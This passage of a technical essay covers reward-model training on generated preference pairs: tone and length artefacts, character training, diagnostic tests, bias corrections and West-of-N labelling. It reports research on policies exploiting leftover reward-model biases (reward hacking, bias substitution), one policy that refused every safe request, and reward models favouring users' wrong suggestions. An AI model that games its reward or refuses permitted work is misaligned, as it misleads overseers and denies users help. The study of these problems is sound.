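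Choosing phrases at random doesn't remove a trace that most of them share, and politeness was probably one such trace. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison between using 16 pairs of phrases and using one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Different phrases can also cover different qualities. The three pairs of phrases for story outlines covered interest, formatting and relevance to the premise. For relevance, the negative prompt made the outline open with a statement that it was on "a slightly different topic".

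### Crossing tone with quality

Politeness affected RLCD's scores because the positive prompts asked for it and the negative ones didn't. Tone can affect scores even when the prompts don't mention it, because a model asked for a helpful reply tends to write a friendly one. Suppose 80% of preferred responses and 20% of dispreferred ones are warm, and the rest are curt. The log-ratio formula then gives warmth $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points and curtness $-1.39$. A warm reply therefore scores 2.77 points higher than an equally helpful curt one, and the reward model predicts that 94% of people would prefer the warm one.

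The solution is to ask for every tone equally often at both levels of quality: helpful and warm, helpful and curt, unhelpful and warm, unhelpful and curt. Half of the helpful responses and half of the unhelpful ones are then warm, so the log ratio for tone is zero. This table shows how the mix of pairs changes if the generator picks the tone of each response independently.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Share before | Share after | Effect on the weight for warmth |
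|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Warm | 16% | 25% | None |
| Warm | Curt | 64% | 25% | Raises it |
| Curt | Warm | 4% | 25% | Lowers it |
| Curt | Curt | 16% | 25% | None |

The simple reward model used earlier for edited pairs scores a response as a weighted sum of its features, and training on a pair changes a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. Suppose helpfulness and warmth are each worth 1 point at some stage of training. When a warm, helpful reply beats a curt, unhelpful one, it already leads by 2 points, so the pair raises the weight for warmth with a force of only 0.12. When a curt, helpful reply beats a warm, unhelpful one, their scores are tied, so the pair lowers that weight with a force of 0.50. With equal numbers of both pairs, the weight for warmth falls until the forces balance at zero.

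A developer might prefer to match tone within each pair, comparing warm replies only with warm ones and curt replies only with curt ones. The reward model then can't use tone to predict the label, but the pairs don't train it to ignore tone either. If its base already favours warmth by 1 point, it will still do so after training. (In a real network, tone shares parameters with many other features, so this preference may drift, but nothing pushes it towards zero.) Minimal edits have the same limitation. Pairs of equally good responses in different tones, labelled as ties, would reduce the preference.

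As with the headings in maths and coding answers, the tone has to be independent of quality for each kind of query, not just balanced overall. Drawing the tone at random for every response ensures this. Length and format have to be independent of quality too, and the developer can draw them at random in the same prompt.

Crossing also assumes that tone shouldn't affect the reward. If users prefer a warm reply to an equally helpful curt one, giving tone a weight of zero is wrong too, and generated pairs can't supply the right weight.

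### When the generator gets the tone wrong

Some of these combinations are unnatural, and generators don't always produce them. A reply meant to be both warm and unhelpful easily becomes sarcastic. The dispreferred reply in RLCD's example about ruining someone's reputation sounds somewhat sarcastic. It begins "By all means, please do" and ends with a reminder that "the Internet never forgets!"

Suppose a developer asks for half of the preferred responses and half of the dispreferred ones to be warm, but 30% of the replies meant to be warm and unhelpful come out cold. If the generator makes no other errors, 50% of preferred responses are warm, compared with only 35% of dispreferred ones. When a warm reply and a cold one are equally helpful, the reward model will then predict that people choose the warm one 65% of the time.

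The tone of the finished text needs to be checked. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI when they generated refusals with specific faults for *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had a language model check whether each response had the requested traits, and sampled another if it didn't. The check needs a capable model. On 518 responses the researchers labelled by hand, a model about the size of GPT-4 judged such traits correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest model they tried only 44%.

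Resampling can introduce its own bias. If the developer resamples unhelpful replies until they sound warm, those that pass may be the more helpful ones, because warmth and effort usually go together. The check should therefore cover helpfulness as well as tone.

### Refusals with and without judgement

In OpenAI's project, tone was part of what the developers wanted to teach. When a user asked for help with a crime, the policy was supposed to apologise briefly and say it couldn't help, without criticising the user. When a user asked for methods of self-harm, it was supposed to decline with an apology that acknowledged how the user felt. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone didn't distinguish between good refusals, bad refusals and answers with forbidden content.

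For each request that called for a refusal, Mu and colleagues could generate four responses: an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and an answer with the forbidden content. The faults included judgemental remarks and illogical changes of subject. The instructions for generating the responses determined their ranking in advance, so this is label by construction with more than two levels.

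A language model estimated the probability that a response contains traits such as an apology or a judgement, and a weighted sum of these estimates was added to the helpfulness score. The rankings were used only to fit the weights, about 20 for each type of response, rather than to train a full reward model. The fit took minutes on a laptop, and about 300 queries per category were enough. Because the score uses a short list of named traits, an accidental feature such as a favourite opening phrase is unlikely to affect it, although mistakes by the model that estimates the traits still can.

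In human evaluations, 97.3% of the resulting policy's responses were free of forbidden content, and it answered 97.0% of the safe requests. A policy trained on human safety labels avoided forbidden content in 100% of its responses but answered only 84.7% of the safe requests. However, training on human labels produced better style. In a smaller version of the experiment, responses to requests that called for a plain refusal had the ideal form 94% of the time with human labels and 77% with the rules.

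The first attempt to train with human labels produced a policy that refused every safe request in the evaluation. In the safety data, which made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, refusals were preferred three times as often as they were dispreferred, because only a third of the safe queries had a refusal among the worse responses. For the other safe queries, the reward model had no examples of a refusal being dispreferred, and it apparently applied what it had learned from the unsafe ones. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing one of the worse responses to every safe query with a refusal from a list of about 50. In generated data, too, a feature has to appear among the worse responses to queries where it is unwanted.

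### Training a character

Some developers want to teach a whole manner of responding. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude 3. Researchers listed traits, such as curiosity and a willingness to disagree. Claude generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several responses to each message with the traits in view, and ranked the responses by how well they fitted. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. The queries, responses and labels were all synthetic, but the labels had to come from Claude's judgement because every response was meant to be in character. Anthropic reports no measurements, and says the process relied on researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

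*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open version of character training, which labels pairs by construction. The researchers described each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, in about ten first-person statements. They wrote several queries for each statement and used Llama 3.3 70B to generate more. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, wrote the preferred responses with the persona's description in its prompt. The model being trained, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote the dispreferred responses without the description. The researchers trained it on these pairs with DPO, then fine-tuned it on text in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

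Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the personas held by having the original model answer a first question and the trained model continue after "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the persona. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO on the preference pairs alone to between 0.86 and 0.95 after both training stages.

GLM 4.5 Air also judged the trained models more coherent than the original models prompted with the persona, in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Gemma 3 4B. But GLM 4.5 Air had written the preferred responses, so preference leakage may have inflated these figures. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their use of models as judges may be circular.

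They conclude that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced general ability. This slightly understates the losses. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. Its results on another benchmark rose by more than ten points, so the training changed more than the model's manner.

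The two responses in each of these pairs differ in character and in which model wrote them. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, which applies the DPO stage to GPT-4.1, says that the preferred responses also came with a scratchpad for reasoning, while the dispreferred ones did not. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to score the persona, GLM's habits and the effects of the extra reasoning together. To isolate the persona, the developer can have one model write both responses under the same conditions and make good and poor answers equally common in character and out of it.

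## How can artefacts be found and removed before people have labelled much?

A reward model trained on generated pairs usually looks accurate on held-out pairs from the same source, because both sets contain the same artefacts. To find an artefact, a developer needs a test in which it no longer correlates with the label. Most such tests need no human labels, so a developer can run them before people have labelled much, starting with those that take the least work.

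### Compare with length

The first test is to compare the reward model's accuracy with the share of pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one. If the two are about equal, the model may have learned only to prefer longer responses.

A reward model can beat the length baseline and still have a length bias, as RLCD's did. The developer can learn more by measuring accuracy separately on test pairs where the longer response is better and on the rest. If the longer response is better in 63% of pairs, a reward model that is right on 80% of all pairs could be right on 95% of that group and only 54% of the others.

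A baseline above 50% doesn't by itself indicate an artefact. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that length also carried some, but not all, of the text's information about the label in two public sets of human preferences.

### Hide the query

The developer can also train a second scorer on the responses without the queries. If it predicts the labels almost as well as the full reward model, the labels hardly depend on what the user asked. In the wine stain example, this scorer could easily reject "Just wash it" but would have no way to reject good advice about a carpet.

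A high score here suggests artefacts but doesn't prove them, since careless answers really are worse and often look careless whatever the question. A low score doesn't rule them out either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes this point about natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Scorers given only the second sentence failed on the "hard" examples, but adding a single word from the first was enough to solve 15% of them. In preference pairs, the preferred source might tend to repeat the user's words, and a scorer can't detect that without the query.

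*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses a related test that needs no training. The test rescores each response under a wrong query and under a generic instruction, and measures how far the score falls. A reward model that uses the query should give the carpet advice a much lower score when the question is about a shirt. The developer has to average over many shuffled queries, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows the scores for each query to shift by a separate constant, and a single comparison could reflect only that shift.

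Some reward models depend surprisingly little on the query. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that when reward models scored solutions to reasoning problems, deleting the question generally changed the score less than deleting parts of the solution.

### Rewrite the response

To measure how much a tone or format affects the reward model's score, the developer can have a model rewrite a response in a different style and compare the two scores. It is better to have the same model write both versions, say a warm one and a curt one, because otherwise the rewriter's other habits may also change the score.

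*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built this way. For most queries, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response, each in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per query. In the three hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. In 2024, a leading reward model was right on only 46.6% of hard comparisons, below chance.

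*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) added a significance test. For each pair, it computed the reward model's confidence in the right answer, $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, before and after a rewrite. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether chance could explain the effect, it randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the original.

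One study applied ten kinds of change to the chat pairs from *RM-Bench* and tested 26 reward models. Five changes affected the query, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant link, and five affected the responses. According to the study's table, 22 models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change, and 15 did so under changes of both kinds (the study's text gives 21 instead of 15). Translating the responses hurt 22 models and replacing words with synonyms hurt 20, while making the responses longer hurt only four.

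These models may still have a length bias, despite the small effect of length. Zang and colleagues rewrote both responses in a pair, so a bonus for length would largely cancel out. Their test shows whether a model's judgement about content stays the same when the style changes. To find out whether the model rewards the style itself, the developer has to rewrite one response and leave the other unchanged.

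They also used each of ten reward models to train two policies, one on ordinary data and one on altered queries and responses. The larger the reward model's effect size in the audit, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation is probably inflated, because they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained the policies on the same benchmark's chat data.

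Rewriting tests only the features a developer thinks of, and a rewrite can change the content by accident. Rewriting also assumes that style shouldn't matter. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a test for cases where style should matter. A generator writes a realistic query that one particular response suits best, without naming that response's style.

### Change the source of the test pairs

Next, the developer can test the reward model on pairs from generators or a construction method not used in training. In the earlier example, the stronger model is correct more often than the weaker one (80% against 60%) and also uses bullet points more often (70% against 30%). This table gives the accuracy of a reward model that has fitted those pairs perfectly, with ties broken at random.

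| Test pairs | Reward model | Scorer that sees only correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Same two generators | 74% | 60% |
| New generators that use bullet points equally often | 55% | 60% |
| New generators with the bullet point habits reversed | 34% | 60% |

On the original source, the reward model with the artefact looks much better than the one without it. The new pairs reverse the ranking.

A fall in accuracy on a new source can also mean that its pairs are harder, so it helps to train a second reward model on that source and test both models on both sources. Good results on a new source are reassuring only if its artefacts differ from those in the first. If the stronger model writes longer answers in both, a reward model that simply favours length can still do well. Liu and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier benchmarks, many of which took the better response from a stronger model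 and the worse one from a weaker model.

### Public benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 queries, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. Its scores ranged from 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% at checking whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u.

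One part of the benchmark tests for arbitrary preferences, such as scoring "red" far above "green" when the question is to name a colour of the rainbow. Each question has several correct answers. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Some of the benchmark's own labels come from how the pairs were built. To get off-topic answers, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter the query slightly and then answer the altered version, much as in Self-Taught Evaluators. They got some of the factual errors by prompting for subtle mistakes. A reward model trained on pairs built the same way may do well on these parts of the benchmark because it detects traces of the method.

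A high score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Benchmarks like these also compare responses only within a query, so they are weak evidence of how well a reward model filters a whole dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, one of which also learned the average human rating for each query. That version was slightly less accurate within queries (75.3% against 76.1%). But when each version kept the 30% of responses it scored highest, people had rated that version's selection 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

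### How far does a small human audit go?

None of these tests measures agreement with the people who will use the model. For that, the developer needs some human labels, and a few hundred are less informative than they sound. If a reward model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% interval is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

ALMoST's reward model agreed with people about 65% of the time, on a test where the length baseline was 59.4%. This is what an observed 65% would mean for audits of different sizes:

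| Pairs labelled | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 52% to 78% |
| 200 | 58% to 72% |
| 600 | 61% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 62% to 68% |

An audit of 200 pairs can show that the reward model beats guessing, but not that it beats a baseline that counts characters. If the model's true accuracy is 65% and the baseline's is known to be 59.4%, an audit needs about 600 pairs for an 80% chance of showing the difference. Splitting 200 pairs into four kinds of query leaves 50 for each, too few to find a problem that affects only one kind.

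The developer can get more from 200 labels by having people label only pairs in which the reward model prefers the shorter response. On pairs where the model and the length rule pick the same response, a label can't show which of the two is more accurate. If people agree with the model on 58% of the 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 65%, which is enough to show that the model predicts their preferences on these pairs better than length does. This sample doesn't estimate the model's overall accuracy. The same approach works for any suspected artefact that a simple rule can detect.

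### Adding ties

If a test exposes an artefact, the developer can generate new data with length balanced or tone crossed with quality, or correct the reward model in other ways. One of these is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the irrelevant feature. For a tie with score difference $d$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. Its gradient is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(d/2)$, so a tie that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing.

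In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to choose among candidate ties. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then score all the ties and keep those with the largest differences $d$. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $d\tanh(d/2)$, so a tie with a difference of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.2.

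They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. In one task, the model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined which was better, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were also correlated with the better hotel in the training data. In the other task, safe responses were always better and usually contained more of a certain emoji. The test data reversed both irrelevant correlations. Selecting 500 ties instead of drawing them at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% in the hotel task and from 59.3% to 68.4% in the emoji task.

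Moya and colleagues could build exact ties because they controlled the irrelevant features, but they leave open how to make reliable ties from ordinary text. Their selection rule makes this problem worse. If a rewrite accidentally removes the warning about the dryer, a good reward model will score the two versions very differently, and the rule will pick that pair first. Someone should read the selected ties before training on them.

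### Generated counterfactual pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that doesn't require naming the irrelevant features. It starts from an existing preference set. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a query, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites responses to be better or worse on one of them. The resulting pairs resemble RMBoost's and teach the reward model what should affect the score.

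Crome also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated query and labels them as ties. If the question is about taxes, "Just wash it" and the careful stain advice are equally useless, so the careful one should get no credit for its length or polish. Adding these ties improved results over the rewritten pairs alone, so the reward model does seem to apply some of what it learns from them to relevant answers, even though it could fit the ties just by scoring all off-topic answers alike.

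Srivastava and colleagues used their method, Crome, to train reward models on UltraFeedback with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, keeping only new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. With Gemma-2-9B as the base and the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds ties, reached 83.5% but did better than Crome on the hard chat questions. In a version of the experiment where the model compares two responses directly, using Gemma-3-27B, a weaker rewriter, still raised accuracy on a test with reworded and cluttered inputs from 60.0% to 67.9%.

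Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between a response and its paraphrase. These helped, but on RewardBench they helped less than ties on unrelated queries. They point out that a paraphrase can change the content by accident, and that paraphrases don't vary in the ways real responses do.

### A penalty during training

If an artefact is easy to measure, the developer can change the loss instead of the pairs. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group responses by the irrelevant feature, such as length, and add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups. They call this causal regularisation. The simple version compares all long responses with all short ones, so it can also penalise real quality if long responses are better on average. The conditional version compares them separately among preferred and among dispreferred responses.

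In one experiment, researchers planted an artefact by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the dispreferred response in the other 20%. They then trained policies and sampled 50 responses to each test query. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of queries. The simple penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

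When Wang and colleagues used the conditional penalty to classify film reviews, it reduced the planted bias the most, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 60%. The simple penalty raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions did much better than the ordinary reward model, so a developer can't tell in advance which version is safe.

### Correcting a finished reward model

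Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct reward models without retraining them. For length, they took correct solutions to school maths problems and had a language model write longer versions. The average difference between the hidden representations of the long and the short versions gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the representation $h$ of every response:

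$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the output layer computes the score as $w \cdot h$, this lowers the score by $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. The correction is largest for responses that lie far along the length direction, and it is zero if the output layer does not use that direction.

Of the five reward models tested, the oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction reduced both faults. It also worked for a bias against expressions of doubt, and partly for a preference for certain positions in a list of options. With all three corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

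Two biases were hard to remove. One was agreement with the user. Even on questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and removing a direction also reduced agreement with users who were right. The other was a preference for the style of particular language models. Developers who train on generated pairs are more likely to introduce the generator's style than any other artefact, so they have to deal with it when making the data.

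### Does the bias just move elsewhere?

Some of the same researchers raise the main objection to all these corrections. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy trained to score well will exploit whatever irrelevant features remain, so suppressing one bias can strengthen another.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained against the leading Skywork reward model, with up to 8 points subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens of response. Each setting was run four times.

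| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change. The researchers' explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy was lost just because the answers were shorter.

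The objection applies beyond this one experiment. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overcorrects, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. They construct four starting policies with the same test data, reward model and correction, so every test score is the same. But the policies behave differently at the start, and training leads to different outcomes. The diagnostic tests above all use fixed responses, so they can find an artefact but can't confirm that a correction has worked.

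Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same query, it left the four newer models favouring shorter responses, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

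The best evidence so far that corrections can improve what a reward model selects comes from two tests. Fein and colleagues had each corrected reward model choose the best of 64 responses. The average correlation between score and length within a query fell from 0.10 to 0.04, four of the five models chose better answers on AlpacaEval, and accuracy on school maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. In a similar test with 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and an ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time. But neither test measured whether the chosen answers became more confident or more flattering, and choosing from 64 samples puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

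Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing policies trained with and without the correction, or at least comparing the responses each reward model selects. They also recommend using starting policies from two model families. The developer should measure length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness, and can do much of this without human preference labels by using questions with known answers. Even then, the bias could have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

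## How should human labels be combined with the generated pairs?

Once people start labelling, the developer has to decide which pairs to show them and how much weight to give their labels relative to the generated ones.

### Which pairs should people label?

Some labels should go to randomly chosen pairs, because an audit of the reward model's overall accuracy needs them. The rest can go to pairs where a label teaches the most. If the reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of its features, the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one label reveals about the weights, is

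$$I = \sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\;\Delta f\,\Delta f^{\top},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two scores and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two lists of features. The factor $\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)$ is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when they differ by 3, since a label the model could already predict adds little. But $\Delta f$ is almost zero for two nearly identical responses, so a tie between near-copies adds little too.

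*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking people about near-ties, because these are the most ambiguous pairs. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use both parts of the formula to look for pairs that have moderate score differences and cover a wide range of responses. They found that each label was more useful when people also compared responses to different queries. These comparisons help to determine the constant for each query, which ordinary pairs leave undetermined.

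At a cold start, $d$ comes from a model trained on generated pairs, so it includes their artefacts. In the earlier example, the reward model predicted with 93% confidence that people would prefer the advice to use a hot dryer. The formula gives that pair a quarter of the value of a tie, so a developer who selects pairs by uncertainty will tend to skip the model's confident mistakes. These mistakes are more likely to show up in pairs where reward models trained on data from different generators disagree.

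It is unclear how much careful selection of pairs helps. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) got significantly better results on small labelling budgets by matching responses as in a Swiss chess tournament than by pairing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in win rate from selecting pairs for DPO from the current policy's responses, although selection made each training cycle take 20 times as long. Its policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and models supplied the labels. Its method picked queries with uncertain responses and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward difference, so it didn't test whether selecting near-ties helps.

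Selection did make training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, it lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks under two of the judges because some runs collapsed, while selection kept its scores almost unchanged. Random choice is still a sensible default for a developer who isn't targeting a particular weakness.

Developers can also speed up labelling by having the latest reward model suggest a ranking before annotators give theirs, as *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. The risk is that annotators will accept a wrong suggestion, and the model will then be trained on its own mistake as if it were a human label.

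### Mixing the data or training in sequence

A small number of human labels may not be enough to correct an error in the generated ones. In the dryer example, 93% of the generated labels favour the dryer when the two responses disagree about it. Suppose only 5% of human labels do, and people labelled 20% of these pairs. Then 75% of all the labels still favour the dryer, and the reward model learns to score the harmful advice higher. Counting each human pair four times lowers the share favouring the dryer to 49%.

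The RLCD paper added human pairs, at a 20% share, both to RLCD's data and to data labelled by a judge, with LLaMA-7B as the generator. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies, and the table shows how often it preferred the RLCD policy.

| Task and quality compared | Generated pairs only | With 20% human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness task, harmlessness | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Harmlessness task, helpfulness | 71.0% | 59.4% |
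| Helpfulness task, helpfulness | 85.4% | 55.8% |

RLCD's lead shrank but didn't disappear. The comparison has no policy trained on the human pairs alone, so it can't show whether adding either kind of generated data helped.

Wang and colleagues did include that baseline when they mixed the pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators with human annotations from HelpSteer2. They trained a judge for one round on each mixture.

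| Generated to human pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human only | 85.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 84.7% |
| 1 to 2 | 85.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 84.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 83.3% |
| 5 to 1 | 85.8% |
| Generated only | 83.5% |

The best mixtures beat the human data alone by 0.2 points, and accuracy rises and falls with no clear pattern, so most of these differences are probably noise. On this benchmark, adding the generated pairs to a good human dataset produced no detectable improvement.

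Wang and colleagues also trained in sequence. They first fine-tuned the judge on HelpSteer2, then used it to write the evaluations of the generated pairs for the next stage. After one round, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% without human labels. After two rounds, the gap had nearly closed, with 86.6% compared with 86.0%.

For a first reward model, it is natural to train on the generated pairs first and the human pairs afterwards, so that people's labels take precedence on the questions they cover. Experiments by Askell and colleagues support this order, since training on web pairs first helped their larger models when only 500 task pairs were available. However, long training on a few human pairs can erase useful things the model learned earlier, so the developer should watch the model's accuracy on human pairs held out from training.

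### West-of-N

A reward model that has learned from some human labels can label more pairs itself. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a base preference model on the human labels.
2. For each unlabelled query, sample $N$ responses from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst response, and make them a new preference pair.
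4. Train a new reward model on the human pairs and the new pairs together.

They used half of each human dataset in the first step, 64 responses per query in the second, and equal numbers of human-labeled and generated pairs in the fourth. Their base model compares two responses at a time, so they ran a knockout tournament in which winners met winners and losers met losers. This takes 94 comparisons for 64 responses, while comparing every pair would take 2,016.

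The next table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with an 11-billion-parameter model. For the last column, the reward model scored 64 responses, and a separate preference model compared the highest-scoring one with a single ordinary response.

| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two ordinary responses, base model's label | 70.2% | 85.0% |
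| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and the worst response (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Letting the base model label ordinary pairs made the new model slightly worse, because many of those labels were wrong. Pairing the best response with the worst avoids most wrong labels. Under the noise model used earlier for judges, a judge that is right on 75% of ordinary pairs puts the best and worst of 64 responses in the right order more than 99% of the time.

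Pace and colleagues found that adding West-of-N pairs helped at least as much as adding the same number of human pairs. Across the datasets, West-of-N raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points, while doubling the human data typically adds about one point.

### When the base model is wrong

The 99% figure depends on the base model's errors being random. Suppose instead that they come from a length bonus that affects its scores as much as quality does. The model is still right on 75% of ordinary pairs, but the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses differ as much in length as in quality, so the preferred response is also the longer one in more than 99% of pairs. The new reward model therefore learns to reward length as much as quality, even though nearly every label is right.

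Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, a West-of-N label is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ when $N$ is very large. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 80%. This limit on the error must hold for every pair, including the unusual ones found by searching through 64 responses. For the dryer, the base model predicts 93% where the truth is 5%, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.88, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

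In the West-of-N experiments, the labels kept getting more accurate up to 64 responses, as measured by GPT-4, and the results showed no reward hacking. The gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate. West-of-N also improved reward models that had trained only on RLCD's pairs or on a judge's labels, so a developer could use it before any human labels arrive, although that is when the developer knows least about the base model's errors.

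People and models are therefore useful for labelling different pairs. A model's labels are safest when the responses are far apart, and Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs may still be worth including if people label them. *CoAct* (2026) describes a training loop in which every round adds both pairs the model labels itself and pairs selected for outside labelling.

### Why responses from the current policy matter

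During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, so it needs to tell those apart. Pairs from contrasting prompts or other models may differ in ways that the policy's responses never do. Old human pairs have the same problem. In the experiments by Pace and colleagues, the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to write the West-of-N responses than those in the human dataset. They give this as a likely reason why West-of-N could match additional human labels.

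They also repeated the method after reinforcement learning, using responses from the updated policy. Accuracy on the old human pairs improved less than before, but the reward model got better at choosing among the policy's responses. A developer who measured only accuracy on the old pairs would have missed that second improvement.

Human labels should also be updated as the policy changes. When Meta built Llama 2, it kept collecting human comparisons of responses from its latest policy. For a cold-started reward model, people should therefore mostly compare the policy's ordinary responses instead of checking the generated pairs. Checking generated pairs measures their label noise, but it may do little to improve the reward model on the responses it will have to score.

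### Growing a small labelled set

A developer with only a few hundred or a thousand human pairs can also create new pairs without writing any text. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, which works on embeddings, a language model's hidden representations of responses. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to a few numbers (16 in the paper's experiments) and to reconstruct it. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed version, reconstructs an embedding from it, and keeps the original label. A small reward model then trains on the real and the new embeddings.

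Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 human pairs and had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses. A strong Skywork reward model scored the chosen responses.

| Training data | Anthropic's human comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human pairs, small reward model | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Eight times as much data, with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 human pairs, full fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0.69 |
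| Eight times as much data, with generated text | 1.93 | 1.23 |

LENS did better than generated text and took 0.2 hours to create the data instead of 3.6. Adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly helped, so the compression step matters. Tao and colleagues prove that the true score difference within a pair shrinks by at most an amount that depends on the noise and the reconstruction error. But the new points stay close to the old ones, so they add no information about people's preferences on subjects the 1,000 pairs don't cover. The scores also come from another reward model, so they don't measure how much people would like the chosen responses.

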